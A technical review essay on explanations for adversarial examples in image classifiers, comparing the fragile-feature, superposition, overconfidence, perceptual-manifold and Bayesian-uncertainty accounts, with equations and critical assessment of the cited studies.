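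But the new training set doesn't require the dimples to come back. The only training points near a cat now lie below the sheet and are labelled "guacamole". A boundary well away from them would pass above the sheet there and put the unaltered cat on the wrong side. The networks trained on Nakkiran's modified examples behaved this way. To produce the 43.7% result, the perturbations must carry information that also varies between natural pictures. If the manifold were flat, directions straight off it could not carry any, because natural pictures would not vary in them. On a curved manifold, off-manifold directions could still be fragile features, because a direction that leads off the manifold at one picture may run along it at another.

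### Features that other learning methods ignore

Ilyas and colleagues tested their features only on networks trained with labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues asked whether the features help other learning methods. They built one set of pictures to match the hidden responses of an adversarially trained network, and another to match those of an ordinary network. A picture in the second set still looks like the random picture it started from, and only a faint pattern ties it to its label.

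They then trained networks on these pictures with labels and with three methods that need none: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same picture; masked image modelling, which fills in missing patches; and a diffusion model. To score each method, they trained a linear classifier on what the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy with the original pictures. For CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the fragile ones. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts that work only for a particular learning method.

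That conclusion is stronger than the scores justify. A method that learns without labels mostly captures what is prominent in a picture, and here the prominent content came from an unrelated picture. The method could miss a faint pattern that predicted the class perfectly, which would still be useful by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

Their transfer results are more of a problem for the feature account. Adversarial examples transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Good transfer therefore requires networks to learn in a similar way as well as from the same data.

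Li, Wang and colleagues also retested the companion experiment with AutoAttack. Networks trained with labels on robust pictures were 18.9% accurate under an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, and 12.4% accurate under an L-infinity budget of 4/255. In a further test of all four learning methods at 4/255, the lowest accuracy was 0.2%. Cleaning the data removes only a little of the vulnerability, so much of it must come from the network or its training.

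Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, suggest how a network could make a fragile feature out of robust ones. Suppose that each of 3,072 random pictures has 3,072 normally distributed values and is its own class. The pictures are about 78 units apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest one withstands any perturbation shorter than about 39 units. A linear network that gives each picture a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others is much more fragile. Its weights for a class must be perpendicular to the 3,071 other pictures, so they respond only to the part of the picture that the others do not share. That part is typically about 1 unit long, while the whole picture is 55 units long. A perturbation of about 2 units is enough to change the answer.

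In this example the fragile feature is a remnant of a robust one, and Gao and colleagues argue that removing it from the data would be a mistake. The example is very unlike real photographs, which have much in common within each class. But it shifts the focus from which features the data contain to how a network represents them.

### Superposition and interference

Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" differently, to mean a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in one of its layers. A layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent many more features than a layer has neurons by letting the directions overlap. This works if the features are sparse, meaning only a few are active on any one input.

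If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. To read out feature $j$, the next layer projects this activity onto $v_j$:

$$v_j \cdot h \;=\; a_j \;+\; \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from every other active feature, weighted by how much its direction overlaps with $v_j$. For example, three features in two dimensions can point 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the other two get false readings of −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each gets a reading of only 0.5. The arrangement works well as long as features are rarely active together.

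An attacker can make overlapping features occur together. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe how small changes to many features, each too weak to matter alone, can add up to a large false activation of another feature. These features may be unrelated except that their directions overlap, which would explain why perturbations look like noise. Gorton and Lewis, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, think superposition may even be the main cause of adversarial examples.

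Superposition in a single layer is a fairly weak amplifier. If 100 features are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps of any one feature with all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. Changing the feature strengths by a total L2 length of 1 can then shift the reading of one feature by √5, or about 2.2, compared with 1 if there were no overlap. Making a reading ten times as sensitive as it would be without overlap would take 100 features per dimension. A large effect would therefore have to build up over many layers, as Gorton and Lewis suggest it does.

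### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in a toy model adapted from a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues. The model compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them with a ReLU layer. An attack succeeds if it makes the reconstruction worse, since the model does not classify anything. Each perturbation was a tenth as long as the average input.

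In the first intervention, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on inputs of different sparsity. Sparser inputs led the models to represent more features per dimension and made them more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped once, at the point where pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, since fewer active features leave an attacker fewer open paths through the ReLUs.

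The second intervention reversed the test by making models more robust and measuring the effect on superposition. New models trained on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary model was about twice that in a robust one. But the robust models were often more robust than expected from their reduced superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

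Nobody knows the true features of a real network or can set its superposition directly. For ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, Gorton and Lewis could therefore test only whether robustness affects superposition, and they had to measure superposition by proxy. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a few features from a large learned list. The autoencoders' errors were smaller on adversarially trained networks, and smaller still when the adversarial training used a larger budget. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and write that they cannot think of another cause.

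If adversarial training made a layer's activity vary in fewer directions, an autoencoder could rebuild that activity more easily even if the features overlapped as much as before. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a different proxy for overlap, the number of features in use, which it estimates from the entropy of an autoencoder's activations. It finds that adversarial training does not always reduce this number, and that the effect depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity.

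Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder features in the last stage of ResNet18. Clean pictures activated 126 on average and PGD examples 351, as one would expect if attacks worked through many features at once. But FGSM examples activated only 128.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the adversarial perturbation itself. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network maps the input $x$ to a narrow hidden layer, $h = W_e x$, and gives class $c$ the score $w_c \cdot h$. There are more classes than hidden dimensions, so the class vectors $w_c$ must overlap.

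A perturbation δ raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ by $(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e\,\delta$. For a given L2 length, the gain is greatest when

$$\delta \;\propto\; W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

In the trained networks, the inputs for each class feed into the hidden layer along nearly the same direction as that class's vector. The best attack therefore changes the inputs for class $i$ in proportion to $w_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$. This would be zero for every class except $j$ and $k$ if the class vectors were perpendicular, but when they overlap, the attack also changes inputs for other classes.

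The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the prediction. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is unsurprising, because the formula is the gradient of the score difference and PGD follows gradients. In a linear network the two should nearly agree, with or without superposition.

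The control experiments are better evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular class vectors, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues added classes but kept the hidden layer the same size, robust accuracy fell steadily. They also forced one class vector to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not perturb that class's inputs.

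How often attacks transferred between networks depended on the data. With seven classes in two dimensions and independent inputs, networks from different random starts arranged their class vectors differently, and an attack on one worked on another only 5% of the time. When the inputs for pairs of classes tended to be active together, the rate rose to 33%. When all the classes were linked in a ring, with neighbours often active together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and the rate reached 98%. The arrangements could still be rotated relative to one another, but rotation changes neither the overlaps nor the best attack. Overlapping features can therefore explain transfer, which leftover random weights could not, provided that correlations in the data force different networks into the same arrangement.

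### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final one and trained the models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other datasets. For each successful attack, they calculated how the perturbation changed the score of every class and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class vectors. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the agreement. One attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

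On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the actual and predicted pushes was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions in effective use from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, which protects against leftover random weights, may therefore increase interference between features.

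However, the two quantities in this comparison are not independent, because both are projections onto the same class vectors. One is the projection of the change in the hidden layer, and the other is the projection of $w_k - w_j$. They agree whenever the hidden layer moves roughly from the old class towards the new one. A successful attack requires such a move, and with only two dimensions the hidden layer has few other ways to move.

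The correlation also does not measure vulnerability. In their September review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the CIFAR-10 transformers' robustness under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the width of the narrow layer changed. If overlap between class vectors were the main weakness of these networks, wider layers should have made them more robust. A weakness in the earlier layers, where nobody measured the overlaps, could explain why they did not.

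Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest perturbation, and they expect superposition to matter most in networks with little spare capacity. Shi and colleagues, who are more cautious, point out that the formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability, and that the control with perpendicular vectors also changed the width of the layer relative to the number of classes. They think the toy models link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is still unknown how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

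### Features and missing data

The superposition account fits with the view that networks fail where they have no training data. Training keeps interference low for combinations of features that occur in the training pictures, but does nothing about combinations that never occur. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expect attacks on overlapping features to lead off the data manifold. On this reading, superposition explains what goes wrong inside the network where training data are missing. It also explains why separately trained networks go wrong in the same way, which missing data alone cannot account for.

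Ilyas and colleagues' account is harder to combine with the missing-data view, in which the network's answer to an adversarial example is an accident of extrapolation. In their account, a fragile feature that predicts the class of new pictures is part of the data, and a network that relies on it has learned something true. More photographs of the same kind would only confirm the feature. The mislabelled-training experiment is good evidence that ordinary PGD examples are not entirely accidents, while Nakkiran's modified examples seem to be accidents.

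Even so, the shape and the faint pattern in a natural picture nearly always agree, and a cat's shape hardly ever occurs with a deer's pattern. Ordinary training therefore never teaches the network which to follow when they conflict. Adversarial training adds pictures in which they conflict and labels them by shape. The fixed-target experiment also used such pictures but labelled them by pattern, and the fresh network learned to follow the pattern often enough to classify 43.7% of the test pictures correctly.

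## The view that networks do not know what they do not know

A classifier that makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs could still be safe to use if it were less confident on those inputs, because people could then ignore its low-confidence answers. Standard networks do not reliably become less confident in this way. Some researchers think this also explains adversarial examples. They argue that a network confidently assigns its known classes to nearly all of input space, although the training data cover very little of it.

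### What softmax confidence measures

Softmax probabilities must sum to one over the classes the network was trained on. A network trained on the ten digits has no output for "not a digit", so it must divide all the probability among the digits even when the picture shows a shoe. Giving each digit 10% would indicate doubt, but ordinary training never rewards that output, because every training picture has a definite label.

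With two classes, the probability of the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

so only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose the scores are $2t$ and $t$, where $t$ is the length of the input along some direction. At $t = 1$ the confidence is 0.73, and at $t = 5$ it is 0.993. If all the training inputs had $t$ near 1, the second input is much less familiar, yet the network is more confident about it. In a linear classifier, the gap is proportional to the input's distance from the decision boundary. The distance to the nearest training example plays no part.

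A network should have low confidence when a digit is halfway between a 1 and a 7. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the input and more data cannot reduce it. Uncertainty about the shoe should be epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) explains that a softmax layer can learn to express aleatoric uncertainty but does not by itself become less confident far from the training data. Low confidence can show that the shoe is unfamiliar only if the network places it closer to a decision boundary than nearly all the training pictures.

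Networks are often less confident about unfamiliar pictures than familiar ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Softmax confidence has an AUROC between 75% and 99%, depending on the datasets and the network. Pearce and colleagues think this is because a deep network's last layers respond to the features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar picture has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so the network's class scores are closer together and its confidence is lower. The same researchers also showed a digit classifier more than 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels, and the patterns with the highest confidence contained noisy traces of digits.

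In Pearce and colleagues' main tests, extrapolation was the smaller cause of softmax confidence's failures. They attributed 4.2 percentage points of the lost AUROC to confident extrapolation and confusion with ambiguous training pictures combined. They attributed another 7.4 points to unfamiliar pictures that looked the same as familiar ones in the last layer, which no rule using only that layer can separate. All the unfamiliar pictures came from ordinary datasets, and Pearce and colleagues make no claim about adversarial examples, which an attacker chooses because the network gets them wrong.

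### Certainty far from the data

The example with scores of $2t$ and $t$ is a simple case of a general theorem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered ReLU networks, which have only finitely many linear regions. In region $l$, the scores are $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. If no $V^l$ has two identical rows, then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

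$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

As α grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the point cannot return to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it must eventually stay in one. From then on, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of the matrix. The class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ overtakes all the others, and its lead grows linearly with α, which drives its probability towards 1. The condition on the rows ensures that ties for the largest slope almost never occur.

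Even after dividing all the scores by a constant, a ReLU network still becomes extremely confident, only farther from the data. Hein and colleagues proved that a radial basis function (RBF) network gives every class nearly the same probability far from the data, so this growing confidence is a property of ReLU networks and not of classifiers in general.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values stay between 0 and 1. To test the effect of this restriction, Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in pictures of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor required was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values in a noise picture exceed 1. When they cut these values back to 1, leaving mostly white pictures with scattered specks, the CIFAR-10 network was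 still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the pictures.

So valid pictures can produce the same unwarranted certainty, but these pictures look nothing like adversarial examples. If a photograph has values close to 1, multiplying it by 1.03 uses up a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the theorem does not cover the network's answers that close to the photograph. The two problems also have partly different remedies. When Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure around noise, the networks still gave confident answers to many adversarial examples.

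### Confident answers to unrecognisable pictures

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) gave early evidence that networks can be confident about meaningless pictures. It used an evolutionary algorithm that stores, for each class, the picture that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step, the algorithm picks a stored picture, changes some pixels at random and runs the network on the result. If the new picture gets higher confidence for any class than that class's stored picture, it replaces it. On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced pictures of static that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

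The same method worked less well on AlexNet, which was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although the pictures for 45 classes reached at least 99%. A second version, which evolved regular patterns instead of separate pixels, reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced pictures with 99.99% confidence, most of them unrecognisable.

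Many of the patterns contained features of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. The network seems to respond to whatever separates a class from the others, even when the rest of the object is missing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier may assign a class far more of the input space than its training examples occupy. An artificial picture in that region, far from any boundary, would then get high confidence. They propose discounting the confidence when the picture is improbable, which requires modelling how probable pictures are as well as how to label them. Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible weight settings, are another proposed remedy.

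None of these pictures is a slightly altered photograph. The regions of high confidence would have to extend close to every photograph to explain adversarial examples as well.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli argue that they do in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all possible pictures that the network assigns to that class with a confidence above 0.9:

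$$\text{PM} = \{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

To sample from this set, they started with an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly changed it in the direction that raised the log-probability of the class. After each step they clipped the pixel values to the range 0 to 1, and stopped when the confidence passed 0.9. They collected up to a million samples this way and measured the samples' dimension by two methods.

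The first is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3. If one of them has only a hundredth of the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to 2.02, so a direction with little variance adds little to the ratio.

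The second method uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds μ with probability $\mu^{-d}$. The median ratio is therefore 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. In high dimensions this method underestimates $d$ unless the number of samples is extremely large, so its results for the networks are lower bounds.

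| Network | Input values | Participation ratio, manifold | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour method, manifold | Neighbour method, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, full size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
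| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

The WideResNet and the ResNet-50 are ordinary networks with a robust accuracy of zero. The threshold for the ResNet-50 was 0.8. For CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a text, the threshold was a similarity of 0.6, about twice what a real photograph gets for a vague description such as "an image of a cat". A line of random letters gave a manifold of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

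Salvatore and colleagues call the difference between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They believe it causes adversarial examples, because if the "cat" manifold nearly fills the space of pictures, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

To make this precise, they modelled the manifold as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

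$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6. The second term is the remaining distance in the other directions, and it disappears when the ellipsoid is large enough. With $D = 3{,}072$ and radii spread evenly between 6 and 30, the squared distance is about 512 when $d$ is very small. At full dimension the formula gives about 11, while the study reports about 50, apparently from its simulation.

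The formula also shows that a manifold can have high dimension and still be far from a random picture. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but its expected squared distance from a random picture is about 468. Even squared distances of 11 and 50 correspond to distances of 3.3 and 7.1, more than the 1.74 that the usual L-infinity budget allows. The ellipsoid supports the general idea, but it does not predict adversarial examples within that budget.

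The main empirical evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. More robust networks had manifolds that were lower-dimensional, down to a participation ratio of about 250, and further from random noise. The average squared distance that the search had to cover was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

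The samples also changed with robust accuracy. A network with 43% robust accuracy produced noise-like pictures for every class, while one with 71% produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from manifolds with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively.

### How much of the dimension comes from the noise

Every search begins with random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If the search changes the picture very little, the samples will have nearly the full dimension whatever the class looks like. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of transformers, describes this bias in the participation ratio. If a set of pictures varies equally in 10 directions, its ratio is 10. Adding noise that makes up half of the total variance raises the ratio to about 40, and noise that makes up 90% raises it to about 756.

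We can also calculate what the starting noise would score before any search. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the measured ratio depends on the number of samples $P$, the number of values per sample $Q$ and the true dimension γ:

$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{PR}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

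For independent noise in every pixel, the last term vanishes, so a million noise images would score 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 130,800 at ImageNet size. The scores for the WideResNet and the ResNet-50 are almost the same as these. By this measure, the samples from the ordinary networks are barely distinguishable from the noise they started as.

The choice of starting pictures also matters for the neighbour method. If every search began with a picture of one uniform colour, three numbers would determine the starting picture and, in the basic algorithm, the final one too. The samples would have only three degrees of freedom, although the network and its perceptual manifold would be the same.

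The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because the figures of 10 to 20 dimensions describe photographs that people have taken, which are only a small part of what people can recognise. Strictly speaking, the set of pictures that a person would confidently call a cat has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a cat with faint noise in every pixel is still a cat. Every non-empty perceptual manifold also has 3,072 dimensions, even in the most robust network. A network's confidence changes continuously with the input, so any picture above the 0.9 threshold has a small ball of pictures around it that also exceed the threshold.

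An older measurement suggests that the problem is not limited to noise. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) searched for inputs that a network would assign to a target class, starting from training pictures of other classes. They restricted each search to a random flat slice through the starting picture and increased the slice's dimension until the search could reach 50% confidence in the target class. Two flat spaces within a $D$-dimensional space generally meet once their dimensions add up to at least $D$, so if the search first succeeds at dimension $d^*$, the class region has an estimated dimension of $D - d^*$. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this estimate was above 3,000 for every class.

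This method counts a region as high-dimensional if it looks large from the starting picture, and a region can look large because it is near. The result confirms that ordinary networks have confident regions close to a photograph in most search directions, but it cannot separately explain why those regions are close.

### Whether high dimension makes a network fragile

The same problem affects the relation between dimension and distance in the 18 networks, because both are measured from the same searches. If a search ends close to its starting point, the sample is still mostly noise and the participation ratio stays high. As the search moves farther, changes guided by the network replace more of the noise, and the ratio can fall. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the method.

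The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy is less circular, but adversarial training may cause both the lower dimension and the higher accuracy. It makes a network's answers change slowly around the training pictures. If they also change slowly elsewhere, a search that starts from noise has to go further to reach a confidence of 0.9, which lowers the measured dimension.

The fixed threshold of 0.9 also affects robust and ordinary networks differently. Robust networks typically have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on test pictures that they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often have 95% or more, so the threshold excludes many of the pictures that a robust network gets right. Dividing all of an ordinary network's scores by 10 would shrink its perceptual manifolds and could only move them further from a given picture. But the network would still choose the same class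 for every input, so its robust accuracy would not change.

Fort and colleagues found the opposite relation for robustness to random noise and 15 common kinds of image damage. Networks that were more robust to these had higher-dimensional class regions, and larger training sets also raised the dimension. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies, but the two use different measures and test different kinds of robustness, so they do not directly contradict each other. They show that low dimension is not a general sign of a better classifier. A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional manifolds by some method other than adversarial training and check whether their robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks had been trained with that aim.

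An attacker starts from a photograph, so distances from random noise are relevant only if distances from photographs behave similarly. Salvatore and colleagues checked this in an appendix by starting searches for the class "truck" from photographs of other things. Across the networks, these distances correlated strongly with the distances from noise and were consistently a little shorter. The check covers only one class, but it supports their assumption and, for ordinary networks, is better evidence than the dimension figures.

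The distances explain much less for robust networks. A squared distance of 600 is about 24 units, although the search does not necessarily find the shortest route. On a good share of test pictures, attackers still fool networks with around 70% robust accuracy by changing the picture by at most 1.74 units. The attack only has to make a wrong class the most probable one, which can happen at a confidence far below 0.9 and so outside every perceptual manifold.

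## The argument that a model aware of its own ignorance cannot be fooled

A single network can assign 0.99 confidence to an answer whether the training data determine that answer or it is only one of several consistent with them. Many other weight settings would fit the same data. If they all give the same answer for a new picture, the data probably determine it, but if they disagree, the confidence of any one of them is partly due to chance in training. A Bayesian neural network bases its predictions on the whole range of plausible settings. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an ideal network of this kind has no adversarial examples, as they define the term.

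### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over weight settings before training. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting ω by the probability that this setting gives to the training labels. After rescaling, the result is the posterior $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data. The prediction for a picture $x$ is an average over the posterior:

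$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega \;\approx\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, \omega_t)$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so researchers draw $T$ settings from the posterior and average their predictions.

The most faithful method in use is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It simulates a particle that slides through the space of weight settings, guided by the gradient of the posterior, and records the particle's position after each long slide. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the recorded settings are true draws from the posterior. But no one can be sure that a run was long enough, as *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out. HMC also takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov,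 Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised chips. To get 720 weight settings for a CIFAR-10 network, they needed as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

Monte Carlo dropout takes far less computation. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. If this continues after training, the network gives a slightly different prediction each time, and researchers treat these predictions as draws from an approximate posterior. The approximation is crude. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, found that it gives the true model a probability of zero on problems with an exact solution.

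### Separating ignorance from ambiguity

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For probabilities $p_i$ it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x,\mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\,H\big[p(y \mid x,\omega)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(\omega; y \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

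Expected entropy is the average uncertainty in the individual networks' predictions and is used to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is how much the correct label would reveal about the weights. It is large when the networks disagree, so it is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split was popularized by *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018), a companion paper by the same two Oxford researchers, Smith and Gal.

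Suppose ten networks each give a probability for the first of two classes:

| Probabilities from the ten networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five give 0.99, five give 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| All give 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| All give 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

One would hope to see the top row for an unfamiliar picture and expect the middle row for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. A clear picture of the first class produces the bottom row, but so does an attack that pushes all ten networks to the same wrong answer. A detector based on mutual information would not flag that attack.

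Smith and Gal note that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. An attack that makes the averaged prediction confident therefore also lowers the mutual information, even if the attacker doesn't know about that measure. If the average reaches 0.99 for the wrong class, the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits.

Mutual information works roughly as it should on inputs that aren't adversarial. Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produced double exposures unlike anything in the training data. Blending the digits' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, produced ambiguous but plausible digits. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures.

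Mutual information is still an imperfect measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a proof that it is not highest under complete ignorance. If the networks' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it is 0.28 bits, far below the 0.92 of the evenly split networks. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with $N$ networks, the two parts of the entropy cannot vary independently when expected entropy is below $1/N$ bits. Ten completely certain networks have a mutual information of 0 if they agree and 0.47 bits if one differs, and no value in between is possible. In the paper's experiments, mutual information also made up a smaller share of predictive entropy in larger networks, down to about a fifth.

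### The theorem

Gal and Smith consider two classes and call a prediction confident if its probability is above $1-\tau$, where τ might be 0.1. They count two kinds of input as adversarial examples:

- an input far from the training data that the model classifies confidently;
- a slightly perturbed version of a confidently classified input, if the model confidently puts the perturbed version in a different class.

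This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes pictures of static, but narrower because it excludes wrong answers given with low confidence.

The theorem has two conditions. The invariance condition requires the model's answer to stay the same under every transformation that preserves the label, such as shifting a digit sideways. The model must also fit its training data perfectly, with a probability of exactly 1 for the correct label. Together these requirements make the model correct on every transformed copy of every training example, a set that may be infinite. The uncertainty condition requires mutual information to rise fast enough away from that enlarged training set. The proof then takes three steps:

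1. The model's output is continuous, and it is exactly right at each point of the enlarged training set. Each point therefore has a small ball around it in which the model is still confident and correct.
2. Outside all the balls, the uncertainty condition keeps mutual information above $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities τ and $1-\tau$. Predictive entropy is at least as high, so the model cannot be confident there.
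3. Every input is either inside a ball, where the model is right, or outside them all, where it is unsure. No input fits either part of the definition.

For τ = 0.1, $H(\tau)$ is 0.47 bits. If each network in the posterior were completely certain of its prediction, more than a tenth of them would have to differ from the majority prediction at every point outside the balls.

### How much the definition assumes

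Gal and Smith proved that a network meeting their definition has no adversarial examples. They state that this does not prove such a network exists, and they left it to experiments to show whether real networks come close to meeting the definition.

No network can meet the definition if it is taken literally. At the outer edge of the balls, continuity keeps the confidence at $1-\tau$ or more, so predictive entropy, and therefore mutual information, is at most $H(\tau)$. But the edge counts as outside the balls, where the definition requires mutual information to be higher than $H(\tau)$. The contradiction disappears and the argument still works if the balls contain every point where the correct class has a probability above 0.8, and only answers with a probability above 0.9 count as confident.

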